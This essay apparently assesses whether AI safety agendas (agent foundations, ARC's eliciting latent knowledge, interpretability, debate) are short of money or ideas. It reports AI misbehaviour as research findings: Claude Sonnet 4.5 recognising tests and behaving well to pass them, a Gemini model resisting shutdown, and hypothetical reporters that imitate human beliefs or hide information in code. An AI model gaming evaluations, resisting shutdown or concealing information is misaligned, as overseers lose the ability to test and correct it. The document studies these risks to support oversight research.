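The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and pursue goals. An AI system runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about, cannot model that world in full, and might change its own program. MIRI's researchers hoped that a theory of AI systems like this would help people design AI that keeps to its intended goals as it becomes more capable. Textbook theory instead treats a decision-maker rather like a chess player, who sits outside the board and can see all of it.

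Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when none of the possibilities being considered is exactly right. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without first fixing where it ends and its surroundings begin. Both are new mathematics, but nobody has turned either into a method for training a safe AI system.

MIRI's income grew quickly. In autumn 2016 it was trying to raise $750,000 and was not sure it would succeed, since some regular donors were giving less, according to *MIRI update and fundraising case*. Donors gave much more in 2017, and MIRI credits them with its growth in 2018. It wanted to hire about ten more researchers within two years. By late 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth was about to join, bringing the research team to 20. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) puts that year's spending at slightly over $7.4 million.

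MIRI's largest effort in those years was a set of new research directions it had started in 2017, alongside its work on agent foundations. MIRI wanted to build AI without relying on gradient descent, the standard process of adjusting a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. It kept most of this work private. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in the 2020 update that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether his team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong, so in the p × e model he could not tell whether p or e had been low.

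Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or looked for a different approach. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and decided not to hold a winter fundraiser, preferring to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors. An organisation that skips a fundraiser because it doesn't know what to do next is probably not limited mainly by money.

In 2021 two cryptocurrency holders gave MIRI about $20 million, nearly three years' spending at the 2020 rate, although one of them limited how much of their gift MIRI could use each year. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time unless governments slowed AI development. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year.

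This history is good evidence that money did not buy MIRI the idea it needed, but weaker evidence about agent foundations as a whole. The search was narrow, with twenty people working mostly in private, and much of the money went to the 2017 directions. Soares also gave up partly because progress was slow compared with how soon he expected very capable AI, and a programme with 50 years to spare might have carried on. Coefficient Giving's grant to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety is partly a bet that other people will see something MIRI missed.

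A small grant could address Soares's uncertainty. At $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay three outside researchers for about 220 hours each to read MIRI's private notes, interview the people involved and judge why the 2017 project failed. MIRI could keep the technical details private and let them publish only their verdict. The project may have lacked staff or good management if the researchers found promising steps that nobody had carried out, but it lacked an idea if they could point to where the theory broke down.

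### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, does theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

In the standard example, which *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains for newcomers, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. By learning to predict what the vault's cameras will show, the system also learns a lot about what happens there. People then train a "reporter", a second program that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. They reward it when its answers match what they can see for themselves.

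Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the system's knowledge into plain answers. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports a theft and the imitator reports that all is well. People can't correct the imitator's mistake in training, because the picture fools them too. ARC looks for a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case, but for every method it had thought of, it could describe a situation where the method failed.

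In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new methods. After judging the first 30 proposals, it paid eight people a total of $70,000. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it eventually received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The total was $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. A proposal earned a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then found a new counterexample to each of the main families of winning proposals.

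One proposal relied on the imitator's answers changing abruptly. Suppose the thief raises the picture in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up too fast for the camera to catch. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the imitator switches from "stolen" to "safe". So people could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the system's internal state has hardly changed. But the system might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" would then be a tiny internal change that reverses the meaning, and the penalty would fall on the translator.

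Eighteen people won prizes for versions of another approach, which rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI system do a task. Honest answers should help because they contain real information. But an imitator could pass the second system the same information in code, for instance through its choice of words. If people blocked that, it could still hide the information in made-up details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

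ARC found some new tricks and counterexamples among the entries, but most followed approaches it had already considered, and it was surprised by how much the entries overlapped. When entrants use known methods, it can mean that only money is missing. Here the known methods didn't work, which suggests that the problem needs an idea the entrants didn't have either. But many of the winners already worked in or near AI safety, whereas the companies that posted problems on InnoCentive reached scientists in distant fields. ARC's prize was therefore a much weaker test of what such scientists could contribute.

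ARC's standard is also very strict. ARC acknowledges that its counterexamples may never come up in practice, so a researcher who would accept a method that usually works could argue that ELK mainly needs experiments.

Later in 2022 ARC published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, on what it calls heuristic arguments. Suppose two safeguards each fail on one input in 1,000. If they seem unconnected, a reasonable first guess is that both fail together on one input in a million. That estimate should rise if both turn out to look for the same warning word. ARC wants a general procedure for making and revising such estimates by examining a neural network's structure. The procedure might help with the vault, because it could flag cases in which the system predicts that a diamond will be visible for an unusual reason. It might also estimate the rate of very rare failures, which are hard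 to find by testing because a one-in-a-million failure takes a million tries, on average, to show up once.

ARC called finding this procedure an open problem central to its work on ELK. In 2024 its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular rare outputs. Estimates based on the models' internal activity were more accurate than simple random testing, but less accurate than testing that concentrated on inputs likely to produce the output.

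Money doesn't seem to be the main limit on ARC's theory agenda. The theory team is small and needs little equipment, and in late 2022 ARC decided to return $1.25 million it had received from FTX's foundation. More money could still pay for more attempts. Now that AI systems can prove difficult theorems, computing power may also help wherever ARC can state exactly what it wants proved.

For about $200,000, a funder could hire two outside researchers for four months to repeat the rare-output test on ten small networks that ARC has not studied. They would give the structural method and the best testing method the same amount of computing. If the structural method did better on most networks, ARC would have a working approach and would need money for engineers and larger models. If it did worse on all ten, the case for a missing idea would be stronger, although four months is a short time in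 which to judge a theory.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal calculations to find out how it produces its answers. The most ambitious want to reverse-engineer whole networks, so that people could check directly whether a model is planning to deceive them. One obstacle is that a network spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. In 2023 and 2024 much of the field worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept.

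Interpretability has grown from a handful of people around 2020 to large teams at the main AI companies and a dedicated company, Goodfire. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The February 2026 round was about as large as Coefficient Giving's total spending on technical safety grants in 2025. But investors' money may not pay for the research that safety needs. A commenter in *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* expected Goodfire to train models against interpretability measures, which could teach the models to pass those measures and make them harder to understand.

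Some of the results are already useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Interpretability researchers found the internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this case to argue for a change of direction.

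That team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, which it said still felt "far out of reach". It now picks practical safety problems and measures progress on tasks that stand in for them. It tries the simplest method first, even if that means reading what the model has written. When a Gemini model resisted being shut down, for example, the team read its written reasoning and guessed that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

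The Google DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows how a well-funded group can mistake effort for progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's internal activity from a few features, but later realised it could not say what a better score meant. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that the reproductions still missed so much that substituting one at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. They were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. In the Sonnet 4.5 case they did no better than the simpler method.

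Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about demand for such work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them, and recent incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. The change is weaker evidence of a dead end than the one at Google DeepMind, where the team also cited its own disappointing results.

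Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thinks the field has probably been bad for AI safety overall because the people who joined it could have done more useful safety work. He made this argument in May 2026 in reply to Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*. He also thinks the field's ambition made the research worse, and wishes researchers had adopted the pragmatic approach earlier or described their progress more carefully. In a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant had already argued that the work failed to explain much of what models could do, while conceding that a new field might still succeed.

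*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, defends the field by listing discoveries that led to better AI designs. But better designs make AI more capable, which doesn't address worries about safety. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding meaningful structure inside networks, and that the main doubt is whether they can finish before companies widely deploy AI far more capable than people. Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that networks may be easier to understand than people think, and drew both praise and scepticism from other researchers, according to Newsroom America.

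Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, defends ambitious research more generally. He replied to the Google DeepMind team that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, and that asking researchers for a plan to produce useful results within ten years steers them away from such discoveries. The team accepts that he might be right and thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it argues that too many already do, because such work is more enjoyable.

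Shlegeris's criticism is hard to test, because nobody knows what these researchers would have done otherwise. Their skills also proved useful for the practical work. But the evidence suggests that the two parts of the field have different limits. The methods for monitoring models and investigating incidents partly work, and Anthropic reports a growing need for this work, so more staff and computing should help. Outsiders also need access to the companies' models, which a grant can't always buy. Some of the world's richest companies have funded complete reverse-engineering for several years, and it still seems to lack an idea.

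A funder could check this with a hidden-goal test, in which some researchers secretly train a goal into a model and others try to discover it. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects. A similar amount should be enough to train sparse autoencoders of three sizes, each with a different budget, on a small public model. Ten analysts would then use each size for a day, and ten more would use only simple methods. Their time would cost about $48,000. If the analysts with larger autoencoders found the goal much more often, money would be limiting the ambitious work after all. If size made no difference, more computing would be unlikely to help, although groups of ten could reveal only a large effect.

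### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, one of its main methods, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and developers reward the one that a human judge believes. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy. AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute pay for much of this research, and no published figure covers all the funding.

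Experiments with debate have given fairly encouraging results. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of questions. Debate again beat a single adviser, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was clearest when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't.

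In debate experiments, hiding a story from the judge is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability between the debaters and the judge. A debater can settle an argument about a story by quoting a line from it, but a dispute about whether a large computer program is safe may have no such line to quote. Researchers know how to run the next experiments, with harder questions, expert judges and longer debates. These mostly need computing and people's time, so money should speed them up.

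Money would help less with a theoretical problem that Christiano and Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion, with a mistake in one step. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. A judge with time to check five steps has a 5% chance of checking the flawed one, and might not recognise the mistake even then. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

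In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates. Experiments can partly answer whether arguments about real AI systems meet this condition, and if they often don't, debate will need another idea.

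Several entrants to ARC's prize suggested using debates or AI assistants to help people label the training data. ARC replied that the imitator in the vault example could learn to predict what a person with such help would believe, and would then be wrong wherever that person was wrong. Debate helps with this only if it lets people detect every deception that matters, and nobody has shown that it does.

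A grant of about $50,000 could pay for a test of the problem of long arguments. Researchers would take questions with known answers and prepare arguments of 10, 30 and 100 steps, some with a planted mistake. At half an hour per debate and $150 an hour, judging 200 debates of each length would cost $45,000. If the judges' accuracy held up as the arguments grew longer, the sensible next step would be larger experiments. If it fell to chance even with stronger debaters, funders should put more into theory. The planted mistakes would have to be hard for the debaters to find, or researchers would learn little from the test about the problem Barnes and Christiano described.

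### Comparing the agendas

The table splits interpretability and debate into two parts each, because the parts of each agenda seem to be short of different things. E marks an entry based on evidence, and J marks a judgement.

| Agenda | Could it use far more money? | Do experts agree on the next steps? | How have established groups done? | Prize or small test | Likely shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
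| Agent foundations | Doubtful: MIRI skipped a fundraiser (E) | No: MIRI's staff went different ways (E) | MIRI turned to policy (E) | None that separates bad theory from bad execution (J) | Ideas |
| ARC's theory | Partly, for more attempts (J) | More on the question than on how to answer it (J) | ARC has partial results (E) | Prize found no solution (E) | Ideas |
| Interpretability: full understanding | Yes, but with doubtful benefit (J) | No (E) | Two leading teams changed focus (E) | Better autoencoder scores taught little (E) | Ideas |
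| Interpretability: monitoring and investigation | Yes, for specific tasks (J) | Mostly (J) | Useful results (E) | Exposed misbehaviour that tests had missed (E) | Staff, computing and access |
| Debate: experiments | Yes, for harder and longer trials (J) | Mostly (J) | Encouraging results (E) | Judges became more accurate (E) | Money |
| Debate: theory | Partly, for more theorists (J) | Not on whether it can work in the worst case (J) | A proof that holds under a condition (E) | Long arguments need a better test (J) | Ideas |

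Two tests are missing because too little information is public. Funders do not publish rejected proposals by agenda. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered at four training programmes, but those reflect what mentors want to supervise more than what newcomers would choose.

Experts would disagree with parts of the last column. Shlegeris is glad that ARC pursued its ambitious theory, despite his view of interpretability, so he doesn't object to every search for a missing idea. Braun might say the ambitious agendas suffer from the way money is given, because he thinks jobs and grants favour safe projects. He also praised people who took risks on ambitious work that did not succeed.

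The diagnosis also depends on the goal, so two funders could agree on all the evidence and still make different grants. Ngo complained that much of the field no longer even tries to solve alignment. Others in the same discussion replied that modest improvements can greatly reduce the danger, and that most progress happens this way. If a funder wants to catch more misbehaviour in next year's models, interpretability looks like the vaccine programme, with methods that partly work and too few people to apply them. But it looks short of ideas, like the battery programme, if the goal is to prove that a model will never deceive anyone.

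The four small grants would cost about $450,000 in total, less than 0.05% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Somebody would have to judge the results, and grantmakers are short of time. They could ask top researchers for help, at least in interpretability, where Braun writes that these researchers are consulted on far fewer funding proposals than they could handle.
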